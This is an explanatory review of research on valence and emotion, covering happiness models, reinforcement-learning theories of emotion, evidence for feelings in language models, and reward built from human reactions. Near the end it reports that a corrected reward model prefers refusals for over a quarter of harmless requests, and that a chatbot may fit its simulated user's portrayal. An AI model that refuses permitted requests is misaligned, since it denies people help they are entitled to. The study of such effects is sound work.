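To separate the three theories, Parr and colleagues compared the patterns of effects each predicts. The weights in Rutledge's model illustrate this. When a gamble pays off, each extra unit received raises happiness by 0.8. Each extra unit expected lowers it by 0.45, because it adds 0.35 on its own but subtracts 0.8 through the prediction error. Under the prediction error theory, the two effects must be equal and opposite, so the theory can account for 0.45 of each. The remaining 0.35 of the first effect comes from the reward alone. Parr and colleagues estimated seven such effects, including those of the option not chosen, and found the mixture of theories that best reproduced them.

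Study 1 used data from the 79 of 101 recruited students who passed its checks. On each trial, students chose between two abstract pictures, then saw how much each would have paid, from −$5 to +$5. Each picture's odds stayed the same, so students could learn which paid better. They rated how they felt in general after choosing on a third of the trials, and after seeing the results on another third.

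Study 2 recruited 191 people online and analysed data from 120. Choosing a picture now won or lost $2, with odds that drifted over time. This time, participants rated how the chosen picture or its result had made them feel. The numbers below show the size of each theory's contribution relative to the total size of the effects.

| Theory | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |
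| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual comparison | 0.24 | 0.09 |

All three theories (reward, prediction error and counterfactual comparison) contributed in both studies. In study 1, prediction error clearly explained more than reward and, less certainly, more than counterfactual comparison. In study 2, reward explained far more than either of the others.

Parr and colleagues link this reversal to how they asked the question. Someone asked how winning $2 made her feel concentrates on the $2, whereas disappointment about what she expected or missed can affect her answer more if she is asked how she feels in general. This explanation is plausible, and they had predicted that the new question would increase the influence of reward. But the payoffs and odds also differed between the studies, so a firmer test would change only the question. Parr and colleagues acknowledge that the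 results do not show which factor matters most outside the laboratory.

### Learning from how a result felt

Study 3 tested whether feelings also influence what people do next. Parr and colleagues recruited 421 students and analysed data from 323. Each trial began with a box containing a $2 win or a $2 loss. The student then chose a picture that would pay −5, 0 or +5 cents. Whichever picture they chose, they had a 50% chance of receiving the amount in the box instead of the picture's payoff.

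Suppose a picture pays a student 5 cents. She has missed out on $2 if the box contained a $2 win, and avoided losing $2 if it contained a $2 loss. As expected, students felt worse about a picture's payoff when the box had contained a win. The box's contents were no guide to how good the picture was, so someone learning only from the money would ignore them. But students were less likely to choose a picture again if the box had contained a $2 win.

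In study 3, every picture had the same odds, although the students didn't know this. In a model of their choices, the feelings that had followed a picture had a weight of 0.51 and the money it had paid had a weight of 0.29, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. Even the part of their ratings that the model of feelings could not explain helped predict their later choices. In studies 1 and 2, past money had the larger weight, but those tasks were designed to make the pictures pay differently, which favoured money.

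Perhaps the students valued each payoff relative to the box, and this comparison determined both their feelings and their later choices. Parr and colleagues reply that if an evaluation determines how someone feels, it is already part of her emotional response. That reply makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition. To show that the feeling itself affects choices, researchers would have to change how a student feels about a payoff without changing how she compares it with the box, and see whether her choices change.

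Parr and colleagues use "reward" to mean the money itself. If reward instead means the number that a person's learning system receives, the same results suggest that it depends on more than money, because 5 cents encouraged a choice less when a student had missed out on $2. In that case, how a student felt may be a better guide to her reward than how much she was paid.

### The same surprise in different people

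Feelings are harder to use as a measure of reward if people respond differently to the same surprise. Wang and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 2,043 people, who answered questionnaires about depression and anxiety and, in four of the experiments, did the gambling task. Symptoms of the two conditions usually occur together, and in this data a measure of depression and a measure of anxiety had a correlation of 0.75. So the researchers divided the questionnaire answers into a part common to both conditions and a part specific to each.

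In all three non-clinical samples that did the gambling task, people with more depression-specific symptoms had steadier moods, and their moods responded less to prediction errors. The same was true of 116 patients with mood and anxiety disorders. Among the patients, the correlation between these symptoms and the response to prediction errors was −0.22, so the symptoms accounted for less than 5% of the variation in that response.

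Anxiety-specific symptoms were associated with stronger responses to prediction errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only one of the three non-clinical samples showed the effect on its own, though it also appeared when Wang and colleagues combined all 1,026 participants. They did not find it in the patients, but they estimate that they would have needed 1,226 patients to detect an effect of that size reliably.

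People with more of the symptoms common to both conditions also had lower baseline happiness. A low rating could therefore come from a bad result, a muted response to a good one, or a low baseline. We would need to know a person's baseline and sensitivity to infer her prediction errors from how she feels, and inferring her rewards would be even harder.

### The missing zero

People can usually tell whether they feel good or bad, and whether they feel better than before. A reward also has a plus or minus sign, but in a task that never ends, the sign makes no difference to what an agent should do.

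Suppose an agent will live forever in one of two rooms. It receives −3 per step in the first and −1 per step in the second. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the totals are −30 and −10, so it prefers the second room. If we add 5 to every reward, the rooms give 2 and 4 per step, and the totals become 20 and 40, so the second room is still better by 20. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the total for every way of behaving, so the ranking of behaviors doesn't change.

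Daswani and Leike argue against defining an agent's happiness as its reward, because a designer can add a constant to every reward without changing the agent's choices. If negative rewards were suffering and positive rewards were pleasure, an agent whose rewards were all negative would suffer all its life, but adding a large enough constant would make it enjoy all of it. Pleasure and suffering seem to differ in kind, and that difference should not depend on a constant that the designer could have chosen differently.

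The argument holds only if the task never ends. A robot that receives −1 for every step in a maze tries to leave, because the penalties stop when it gets out. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, it earns 1 per step for staying and has a reason never to leave. Zero is now the value of stopping, but it need not be the point where feelings turn from bad to good. Someone may leave a pleasant party for a better one, or stay in a miserable job because of what the pay will let her do later.

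The argument shows only that preferences cannot reveal a zero point for reward, so a brain may still have one. Keramati and Gutkin's theory has a natural zero, the reward for anything that leaves the drive unchanged. Dopamine neurons also have a resting rate, but firing at that rate means things are going as expected, which can happen in good times or bad.

### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike define an agent's happiness as its prediction error, R + γV(s′) − V(s), so an agent is happy when this is positive and unhappy when it is negative. Under this definition, adding a constant to every reward has no lasting effect on happiness. In the example of the two rooms, the extra 5 per step eventually raises every estimated value by 50. The error then gains 5 from the reward and 0.9 × 50 = 45 from the next state's value, but loses 50 from the previous state's value, so it is the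 same as before. The extra reward makes the agent happier only until it has learned the new values.

The definition has two parts, called payout and good news. Payout is how far the present reward exceeds what the agent expected, and good news is how far its forecast of later rewards has improved. In the paper's example, an airline passenger receives a free drink just before an announcement that the engines have failed. The drink gives her a small positive payout, but the announcement sharply lowers her forecast of later rewards, so she is unhappy. A passenger who had expected a crash all along would barely change her forecast and could still be pleased about the drink.

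Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero, because its good and bad luck cancel out on average. They compare this with evidence that many people return to their usual level of happiness after winning the lottery or becoming disabled, as they learn what to expect. They admit that their definition of happiness does not explain why people's usual levels differ.

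Suppose one agent receives a reward of 10 at every step forever, and knows it. With a discount rate of 0.9, it values its future at 100, so its error is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0. Another agent receives −10 at every step forever and knows that too. It values its future at −100, so its error is −10 + 0.9 × (−100) − (−100) = 0. The proof therefore implies that, under the definition, the two agents are equally happy. This is hard to accept, because a person in severe, constant pain doesn't stop suffering when she learns exactly how much it will hurt tomorrow.

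Daswani and Leike could reply that she is in pain without being unhappy in their sense, because they distinguish happiness from pleasure and treat pleasure as the reward itself. But this brings back the problem of the missing zero, because their definition sets a zero point only for happiness, not for pleasure and pain. Adding 20 to every reward would turn the second agent's −10 into 10, and its pain into pleasure, without changing any of its choices.

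If happiness is getting more reward than expected, then pessimism can make an agent happy. An agent that always expected less than the worst possible outcome would be pleasantly surprised at every step, however bad its life was. Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent would not act sensibly and may miss good outcomes because it never tries anything new. This is a good reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would be happy.

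Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the ratings from Rutledge's phone game, leaving out 762 people whose ratings never changed. On average, its predictions correlated at 0.56 with a person's ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's model and 0.59 for one based only on accumulated rewards. They call the result inconclusive. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so the prediction error and the reward were often nearly equal. Parr and colleagues' finding that reward also contributes separately to how people feel is stronger evidence that valence is more than prediction error.

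### Looking for valence in language models

Researchers have also begun to look for valence in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three recent studies that report something like it. Williams considers only functional valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not they are conscious.

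Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about 171 emotions. The main way this activity differed between emotions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, presented as the model's own, and asked which had made the model happier. Han and colleagues trained a small model to find rewarding squares and avoid penalised ones in a maze, and found a direction in its internal activity that separated success from failure. This direction also tracked whether the model answered questions correctly in other tasks.

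Williams accepts that these studies found internal states with some of the basic features of valence. The states can be positive or negative, vary in strength, and come and go with what the model is processing. They also respond systematically to circumstances. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the activity that Sofroniew and colleagues studied shifted steadily as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. The states also appear without anyone asking the model how it feels.

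But a belief about what is good, a preference or a judgement about someone else's feelings could have all these features. Han and colleagues describe their direction as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Williams points out that a cool-headed chess player can estimate how well a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. Training a model with reward doesn't show that it has feelings either, because the reward changes the model's parameters from outside, and the model can learn from it without having any internal state that represents it.

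Pleasant feelings normally make an animal seek more of what caused them, and unpleasant feelings make it seek less. Ren and colleagues came closest to testing this in models by giving them a way to end a conversation. The models were more likely to end the kinds of conversation that they reported made them less happy, though this link was much stronger in some models than in others. But they may have done so because they had learned that such conversations were inappropriate. None of the three studies tested whether a model would try to change its own state, as a person does by taking a painkiller for a headache.

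Valence may also let an animal compare very different options on one scale. Williams finds the best evidence for such a scale in a study by Gilg and colleagues, who changed which task a model chose by altering its internal activity along one direction. However, removing this activity left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and the method had no effect in a larger model. Even if a model had such a scale, that would be only weak evidence of valence, because brains seem to use some measures of value that have little to do with pleasure.

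One result counts more directly against valence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same internal patterns for its own apparent emotions, the user's emotions and those of characters in stories. A person feels her own pain but only knows about a friend's, and these patterns showed no such difference. Williams allows that some other part of the model might make this distinction, but thinks the patterns may be closer to beliefs about characters' emotions, including those of the assistant that the model plays.

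Moods also affect how people and animals think. A sad person remembers more sad events, and an anxious animal is more likely to treat an unclear signal as a sign of something bad. None of the three studies looked for such effects. Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out functional valence in language models. Researchers could learn more by altering the activity that Ren and colleagues linked to a model's reported happiness, keeping the conversation the same, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to end it.

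## What makes fear different from anger when both feel bad

A woman skids on ice while driving. Later that day she finds that someone has scratched her parked car, realises she forgot her brother's birthday, and hears that her grandmother has died. She is likely to feel fear, anger, guilt and grief, in that order. All four are unpleasant, and she might rate two of them equally bad. But fear makes her brake, anger makes her look for the culprit, guilt makes her apologise, and grief leaves her with nothing useful to do. If we had only a number for how good or bad she felt, we could not explain why equally bad feelings lead to such different behaviour.

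### Judging what has happened

Appraisal theories explain the differences between fear and anger by how a person judges what an event means for the things she cares about. This judgement is called an appraisal, and *Beyond Valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) describes it along six dimensions: how pleasant the event is, how much effort it requires, how much attention it demands, how certain the person is about what is happening, how much control she has, and who is responsible.

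The driver's fear during the skid and her anger at the scratch are both unpleasant, but they differ in other ways. During the skid she does not know whether she will hit anything, and she can barely steer. When she sees the scratch, she knows what has happened and believes that someone is to blame. Grief follows a loss that is certain and that nobody can undo. Guilt requires more thought. Broekens (2018) points out in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* that a guilty person has to recognise that other people exist, imagine being one of them, judge that this person came to harm, and realise that she helped to cause it.

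### Fear, anger and the estimate of risk

Lerner and Keltner also proposed that an emotion affects later decisions by inclining people to judge new events in a way that fits the emotion. An angry person should feel certain and in control, and so think that new risks are small, while a frightened person should think they are large. If only unpleasantness mattered, both would be pessimistic.

*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports four studies of how the two emotions relate to risk. In the first, 75 students answered questionnaires about how prone they were to fear and anger, then considered two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save some of them for certain, and the other was a gamble on saving them all. Fearful students tended to prefer the certain programme, while angry students were more willing to gamble.

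In the second study, 601 students estimated their chances, compared with other people's, of experiencing events such as a heart attack or marriage to someone wealthy. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry students were optimistic, much like happy ones. In the third study, the effects of fear and anger differed most for events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous, which leave more room for interpretation. In the fourth, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger and found the same pattern. This suggests that the emotions themselves change judgements of risk, and that the results do not merely reflect the kinds of people who are often afraid or angry. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that, in a representative sample of 973 Americans after the September 11 attacks, fear raised estimates of risk and led people to plan more precautions, while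 anger lowered both.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans online and got mixed results, which they report in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. The numbers below come from a draft of that paper. Each is the change in willingness to take risks (scored from 1 to 6) or optimism (−4 to 4) associated with one more point of anger or fear, holding the other emotion and happiness constant.

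| Judgement | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Optimism about all events | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| Optimism about good events | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 |

Anger and fear had opposite relationships with overall optimism, as the theory predicts. But the relationship between fear and willingness to take risks was too small to distinguish from zero, and both emotions were associated with pessimism about bad events. Angry people therefore thought both good and bad things were more likely to happen to them, so "optimistic" doesn't quite describe them.

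Anger predicted optimism only when Lu and colleagues compared people who were equally fearful and happy. Without that adjustment, the correlation between anger and optimism was −0.15, so angrier people were slightly more pessimistic. The adjustment matters because angrier people in this sample also tended to be more fearful (a correlation of 0.54) and less happy.

Lu and colleagues added hope, which is pleasant but, according to appraisal theory, involves little sense of certainty or control. If those appraisals drive judgements of risk, hopeful people should resemble fearful ones when events are ambiguous, but they were optimistic. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the questionnaire is based on a definition of hope as a sense of being able to plan for and reach one's goals. People who score highly on it may feel that they have plenty of control.

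The evidence that fear and anger affect judgement differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that certainty and control explain why. The difference alone is a problem for any account that describes both emotions only by how unpleasant they are. However, Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth study, so their results cannot show whether the emotions cause the differences.

### What an emotion is about

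An emotion also has an object, the thing it is about. The object need not be the cause. Lack of sleep may cause a man to be angry with his daughter for spilling milk. The object may not exist, as when someone hears the cat and is afraid of a burglar.

An emotion also involves a view of its object. Someone who is afraid sees the object as dangerous, and someone who is angry sees it as having done wrong. An emotion can be mistaken because this view can be wrong, as when someone fears a burglar but nobody is there. A forecast of reward can be mistaken too, but only by being too high or too low.

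Phobias make it harder to say what distinguishes fear from anger, because they suggest that fear doesn't require believing something is dangerous. A man can be terrified of the spider in his bath even though he sincerely believes it can't hurt him.

Appraisal theorists can reply that not every appraisal is a considered belief. Broekens describes a version of the theory with several levels of appraisal, the simplest of which develop first in childhood. The man may have a quick, simple appraisal of danger that persists alongside his belief, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. But if the only evidence for this appraisal is that he is afraid, the appraisal does not explain his fear. We would need a separate sign of it, such as a tendency to overestimate how fast the spider is moving towards him.

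A stored value can explain why the fear lasts. Suppose a childhood fright left the man with a value of −8 for spiders. Reading that spiders are harmless does not change this value, which updates only through experience. Uneventful encounters would raise it towards 0, but he leaves the room every time, so he never corrects it, much like the rat that stopped choosing the tone. This account predicts that staying near spiders will help him more than reading about them, and exposure therapy for phobias works on a similar principle.

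However, a spider that disgusted him could also have a value of −8. The stored value helps explain why he stays away and why his belief makes so little difference, but it doesn't explain why he feels fear rather than disgust.

### Emotions as other parts of a learning system

Even if no emotion corresponds to the reward signal, different emotions might correspond to other quantities in a reinforcement learning system, such as its forecasts and prediction errors.

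Broekens, a computer scientist, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of the reward prediction error, which he calls the temporal difference error. Joy occurs when a situation has just become better than expected, and distress when it has become worse. Hope and fear are the same errors, but they arise when a person imagines a future event. Relief and disappointment correct an earlier fear or hope.

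Broekens describes a family trip on which his six-year-old son climbs rocks without fear. Later the boy looks into a deep ravine while his mother holds him, and she is afraid, although climbing the rocks was more dangerous. On Broekens's account, she imagines her son falling, which produces a large negative error. She knows that the fall isn't happening, but she feels the error as if it were real. The boy isn't afraid because he doesn't imagine falling.

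A woman is waiting at an airport to fly home. Being home tonight is worth 10 to her, and a night in the terminal is worth 0. Nothing rewarding happens while she waits, and for simplicity, later rewards count as much as immediate ones. At first she is sure the plane will leave, so her situation has a value of 10. Then the departures board shows a storm warning, and she thinks the chance of a cancellation is 50%, so the value falls to 5.

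| Event | Reward + new value − old value | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the warning | 0 + 5 − 10 = −5 | Distress |
| She imagines a cancellation | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 | Fear |
| She imagines boarding | 0 + 10 − 5 = 5 | Hope |
| The airline cancels the flight | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 | Distress and disappointment |
| Or boarding begins | 0 + 10 − 5 = 5 | Joy and relief |

Her distress at the warning and her fear of a cancellation are errors of the same size and sign, but the distress responds to something that has happened and the fear to something she imagines. Distinguishing them this way improves on a scale that runs only from bad to good. It needs no extra reward signal, but she must have a model of the future.

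The theory also explains why babies show distress before they show fear. Broekens cites research showing that distress appears in the first months of life and fear at around seven or eight months, when infants may have begun to anticipate events. The theory could explain why rumination is so painful, because each imagined misfortune produces another negative error.

Oddly, this implies that certainty should remove fear. If the woman already knew that the airline would cancel, her situation would be worth 0, and imagining the cancellation would produce an error of 0 − 0 = 0. Broekens accepts that a person feels no fear when she has already taken the future event fully into account, which agrees with the appraisal theorists' view that fear involves uncertainty. But a patient may dread the tenth in a course of painful injections, even though she knows exactly when it will come and how much it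 will hurt.

### Where anger goes missing

Now suppose there is no storm, but the flight is overbooked and the woman again has an even chance of getting home. A clerk then gives the last seat to a friend of his. Her value drops from 5 to 0, so the error is −5, the same as when the storm caused the cancellation. The error therefore doesn't distinguish her anger at the clerk from her disappointment about the storm.

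Broekens recognises this difficulty. His earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, suggests starting with joy, distress, hope, fear, relief, disappointment and boredom. He says anger, pride and shame are harder to model because they need a concept of agency, which reinforcement learning agents do not inherently have. But his own evidence on development fits this explanation poorly, because anger appears at around four to six months, before fear, although it should require more understanding if the explanation is right. Perhaps this early anger is only frustration, which need not be directed at anyone.

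We could add another quantity, the difference between what the woman got and what she would have got if the clerk had acted differently, but it would not fully explain her anger. She ended up with 0 and would have had 10 if he had given her the seat, so the difference is −10. This quantity would not apply to storms, because they do not choose between actions. Guilt could be the same comparison applied to one's own actions. However, if the clerk gave the seat to a child who urgently needed to reach a hospital, the difference would still be −10, and the woman may not be angry at all. Her anger depends on whether she thinks he should have acted differently, so we still need something like an appraisal of responsibility.

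Fear and anger also prompt different actions, but the theory explains this difference less well. Broekens holds that an emotion's valence and intensity determine how strongly it motivates, and that an emotion does not necessarily motivate a particular behaviour. He classes the startle response and aggressive rage as "proto-emotions", hard-wired reactions that fall outside his definition. This keeps the definition simple but leaves out some of the clearest differences between fear and anger.

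It is also unclear which quantity should get which name. Broekens gives the example of control. One proposed measure compares the value of the present situation with the value of the next, to indicate how completely the agent has learned how its world works. Another is the gap between the best and worst values available next, which reflects the agent's freedom of choice. He finds them equally plausible, but they can give different results. A prisoner whose days are all the same might have a lot of control by the first measure, because he can predict each day perfectly, but none by the second, because nothing he does makes any difference.

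A single error can provide several signals. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) average the sizes of an agent's recent errors, so −5 counts the same as 5. They call the result "Insight" and intend it to show human teachers that a robot is learning even when it seems to be failing. They use the human "Aha!" moment only as a metaphor. To show that a signal corresponds to an emotion, researchers would have to use it to predict when people feel that emotion and what they do next. Broekens proposes tests of this kind, such as whether a signal for fear fades when the danger stops appearing.

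### Distance from a goal

Some recent models start from goals instead of prediction errors. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theory by co-author Agnes Moors, a psychologist. Appraisal theories explain emotions by how people evaluate events. Moors's theory also considers how people evaluate their possible responses. They first compare their situation with a goal. If the two differ, they can change the goal, reinterpret the situation or act. If they act, they take the action with the highest expected utility.

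In the model, affect is the sum of two parts. The first is negative while the agent is short of its goal, and grows with the distance and with the importance of the goal. When the agent reaches the goal, this part becomes positive. The second is the chance that the best available action will achieve the goal, multiplied by the goal's importance. With an importance of 1, an agent that has not reached its goal has

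affect = −distance + chance of success

In one simulation, an agent walks along a corridor towards a goal. Each step has a 90% chance of taking it forward and a 10% chance of dropping it into a trap. Five steps away, its chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so its affect is −5 + 0.59 = −4.41. One step away, its affect is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. If it then falls into the trap, which counts as 8 units from the goal and has no exit, its affect drops to −8.

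The greater distance accounts for 7 of this 7.9 fall, and the lost chance of success accounts for 0.9. Hilpert and colleagues identify the first with loss and the second with disappointment. The total is a single number and cannot distinguish these two bad feelings, but its parts can. The relative sizes of the parts mean little, however, because the model measures distance in steps and chance on a scale from 0 to 1.

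Hilpert and colleagues define affect as a single dimension from negative to positive, so their model is not meant to distinguish fear from anger. Their simulations include only one goal, and the agent neither learns nor carries feelings over from one moment to the next. The team assumed simple formulas because the theory does not specify any, and they have yet to compare the results with human feelings.

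Moors's wider theory may be able to explain the difference between fear and anger, because it says that what people do and how their bodies react depend on which responses look promising as well as on how far they are from their goals. A driver in a skid might see braking as her best option, while the owner of a scratched car might see confronting the culprit as hers. A grieving person can't restore what she has lost, so she would have to change her goal or her understanding of the situation. These differences would come from the options each person considers, even if all three were equally far from their goals.

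### A change in priorities

*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also draws on Moors's theory, but models emotion as a change in which goals come first. Its simulated agent has three objectives: achievement, energy and safety. One part of the agent has already learned how to act for any weighting of these objectives. Another part, a separate network, sets the weights, which add up to 1, based on the current situation.

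Suppose the agent can gather fruit or run away, and that it forecasts these results:

| Action | Achievement | Energy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather fruit | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Run away | 0 | 1 | 6 |

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, gathering scores 3.6 and running scores 1.4, so the agent gathers. If a threat shifts the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, gathering scores 1.5 and running scores 4.9, so the agent runs. The shift, which resembles fear in its effect on behaviour, changes what matters most rather than simply making everything seem worse.

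Liu and colleagues rewarded the second network only for a higher-level goal, such as long-term survival, and it learned from that reward when to change the weights. For example, the agent could put energy first while it was still able to find more, then switch to achievement when it no longer could. In their simulations, the agent survived better than agents with the fixed weights they tested.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that their system is a complete model of human emotion, or that it produces subjective feelings or bodily responses. They also say that its weights do not correspond to labels such as fear or happiness. It would be hard to match anger to any of the three objectives, although a designer could add an objective for fair treatment. Neither a high weight on safety nor a low reward specifies a threat.

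The network that sets the weights still learns from a single reward. A brain might similarly develop several distinct emotions because they helped it get one kind of reward, but fear and anger would differ in how it had learned to use its goals, forecasts and knowledge of other people.

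## Using people's reactions as the reward for an AI system

Developers often base an AI system's reward on people's reactions, such as which of two answers they prefer, whether they smile, or what they type next. They do this because some tasks, such as helping someone write to a grieving friend, don't provide a score the way survival does for a simulated animal. With this kind of reward, people's feelings and values affect the system only if they show in the reaction and are still reflected once it is converted into a number.

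### From comparisons to rewards

In the usual method, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

As Peng, Qi and colleagues explain in *WILDREWARD* (2026), conventional reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the probability that someone prefers A is

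P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. We can also run the formula backwards. If people choose A with probability p, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a woman who has just lost her job, a cheerful one (A) and a solemn one (B). Sixty people always prefer A and forty always prefer B, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Now suppose one person compares the same replies 100 times. She finds them almost equally good and chooses A 60 times, so the gap is again about 0.41.

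A chatbot that always gives the reply with the higher reward will give the cheerful one in both cases. The person who wavers loses very little, but in the divided group, forty people get the reply they like less every time.

The gap also reflects how far people agree, not how much the choice matters to them. If 99% of people prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the gap is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, which is eleven times as large as the gap between the cheerful and solemn replies. The forty people who prefer the solemn reply may find the cheerful one deeply hurtful, but each of their choices counts once, just like a choice about spelling.

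Adding a third reply can help distinguish a divided group from one person who wavers, but the formula cannot represent the difference. Suppose sixty people rank A over B over C, and the other forty rank them in the opposite order. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. In the formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.405. If A and B differ by that much, and so do B and C, the gap between A and C must be about 0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. No three rewards can therefore produce 60% in all three comparisons.

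This problem comes from averaging over people, which a reward does not have to do. Developers could reduce it by giving the reward model information about who is asking, so that rewards can differ between people. However, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of attempts to build emotion into AI, that training on average preferences pushes chatbots towards one uniform, helpful personality. They add that a chatbot trained this way learns which comforting phrases get high ratings, but not whether its words comforted anyone. The reactions of the person it is talking to might provide that information.

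### Faces and brain signals

People's faces react without any effort. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to recover rewards from these reactions. Seventeen participants watched a computer-controlled taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid participants in proportion to the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to want it to do well. They told participants that their reactions were being recorded for research, but did not ask them to teach the taxi anything.

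The six authors first tested how well they could infer rewards from the faces themselves. They watched the recordings alongside a version of the game that hid what each object was, then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. On average, they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the best scorer, at 78%, did clearly better than chance.

Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to estimate the reward from facial expressions and head movements. The network had no information about the taxi or the grid, so in principle it could work for other tasks. They report that it could rank events in the game, help the taxi improve from live reactions, and evaluate a robot sorting cans for recycling.

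Faces are hard to interpret because, according to the paper, a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People also react late or in anticipation of an event. The pay scheme removed another difficulty by giving every participant the same interest in the taxi. At home, someone may laugh when a robot drops a cup because she finds it funny, and a network trained on the taxi game could mistake her laughter for approval.

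Other researchers have used brain signals. When someone sees a machine make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can often detect a characteristic change in voltage, called an error potential, within a second. A robot can treat this as a penalty, even if the detector is unreliable. If the detector correctly classifies 75% of both good actions and mistakes, and the robot receives +1 for each action classified as good and −1 for each classified as a mistake, a good action earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average and a mistake earns −0.5. The robot can still learn which is better, although it needs more attempts. But the penalty is the same whether the mistake amused, annoyed or frightened the person watching.

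### What users write next

Chatbot users also react in writing. Peng and colleagues studied a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They found that 82% of the messages expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative, such as pointing out an error, and only 1% were positive, such as saying thank you.

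Peng and colleagues had a language model sort the messages into five levels of satisfaction. They discarded most of the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 answers labeled 1 (explicit rejection), 2 (correction of an error), 3 (positive engagement) or 4 (explicit satisfaction). Positive reactions were rare, so they also counted about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because the same user had reacted positively to a similar exchange just before or after.

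The reward model WildReward estimates the probability of each label and outputs the average label, weighted by those probabilities. An answer with an even chance of a 2 or a 3 gets a reward of 2.5. An answer that half of users would reject outright (1) and half would love (4) also gets 2.5. WildReward does not use the Bradley-Terry formula, but its final number hides disagreement in a similar way.

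The reactions did contain useful information. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, which tests whether a reward model can choose a factual answer despite misleading differences in style and length, the larger version of WildReward scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward did better because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. On a test of which answers people prefer, WildReward scored 62.5%, slightly below the best conventional model's 64.6%.

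Reward models also improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. This may be because a few people's habits then had less influence.

Some reactions were misleading. Users often got angry when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, and a reward model trained on their anger would learn that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. They then compared the smaller version of WildReward with one trained without the correction:

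| Test | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is sensitive | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues present the correction as an improvement, and it clearly was one for sensitive requests. But after the correction, the reward model also preferred a refusal in more than a quarter of the harmless cases (second row). The developers could not use users' anger to separate sensitive requests from harmless ones, so they had to decide which reactions were justified. WildReward's rewards therefore partly reflect the developers' judgement, even though it learned from users' reactions.

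### The feelings of a simulated user

Real users react slowly and cannot take part in thousands of practice conversations. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a language model that plays a person in need of support. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, an aim for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make this person feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

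Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 such scenarios. Its average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations in which the user's score ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model lost little of its ability in mathematics and programming.

By default, however, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the users in both training and testing, so the chatbot may have learned how DeepSeek-V3 portrays a comforted person's feelings. With more demanding and reserved simulated users, the trained chatbot's score fell to 59.6. In everyday conversations it scored 62.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3. The trained chatbot had improved beyond its training scenarios, but by less than the headline result suggests.

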